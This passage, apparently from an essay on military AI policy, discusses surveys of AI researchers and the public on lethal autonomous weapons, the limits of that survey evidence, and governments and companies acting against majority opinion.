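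AI researchers are more firmly opposed, though their opposition depends on what they are asked about. In 2019, Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while few objected to work on military logistics. A 2020 survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked 160 American AI professionals about working with the Pentagon in general, and only about a quarter viewed it negatively. The second sample is small, and people who dislike the Pentagon may have been more or less likely to reply. Still, both results suggest that a ban on autonomous weapons would have far more support among researchers than a ban on military AI.

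None of these surveys is good evidence of what a state would do. The respondents were judging a hypothetical weapon and faced no consequences for their answers. Horowitz measured opinions just after people had read a short text, while a real decision would follow months of argument from both sides. Most of the experiments had American respondents, so they don't show how people in Russia or China would react to an American programme. Public opinion also has less influence on weapons policy in those countries.

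Governments also act against majority opinion. Most respondents in both the United States and Russia opposed autonomous weapons in the Ipsos survey, yet these were the two governments that resisted a commitment to binding rules in Geneva in November 2026. Companies also act against the views of some of their employees. Clearinghouse lists a brief supporting Anthropic that employees of OpenAI and Google signed in a personal capacity, but both companies continued to supply the Pentagon.
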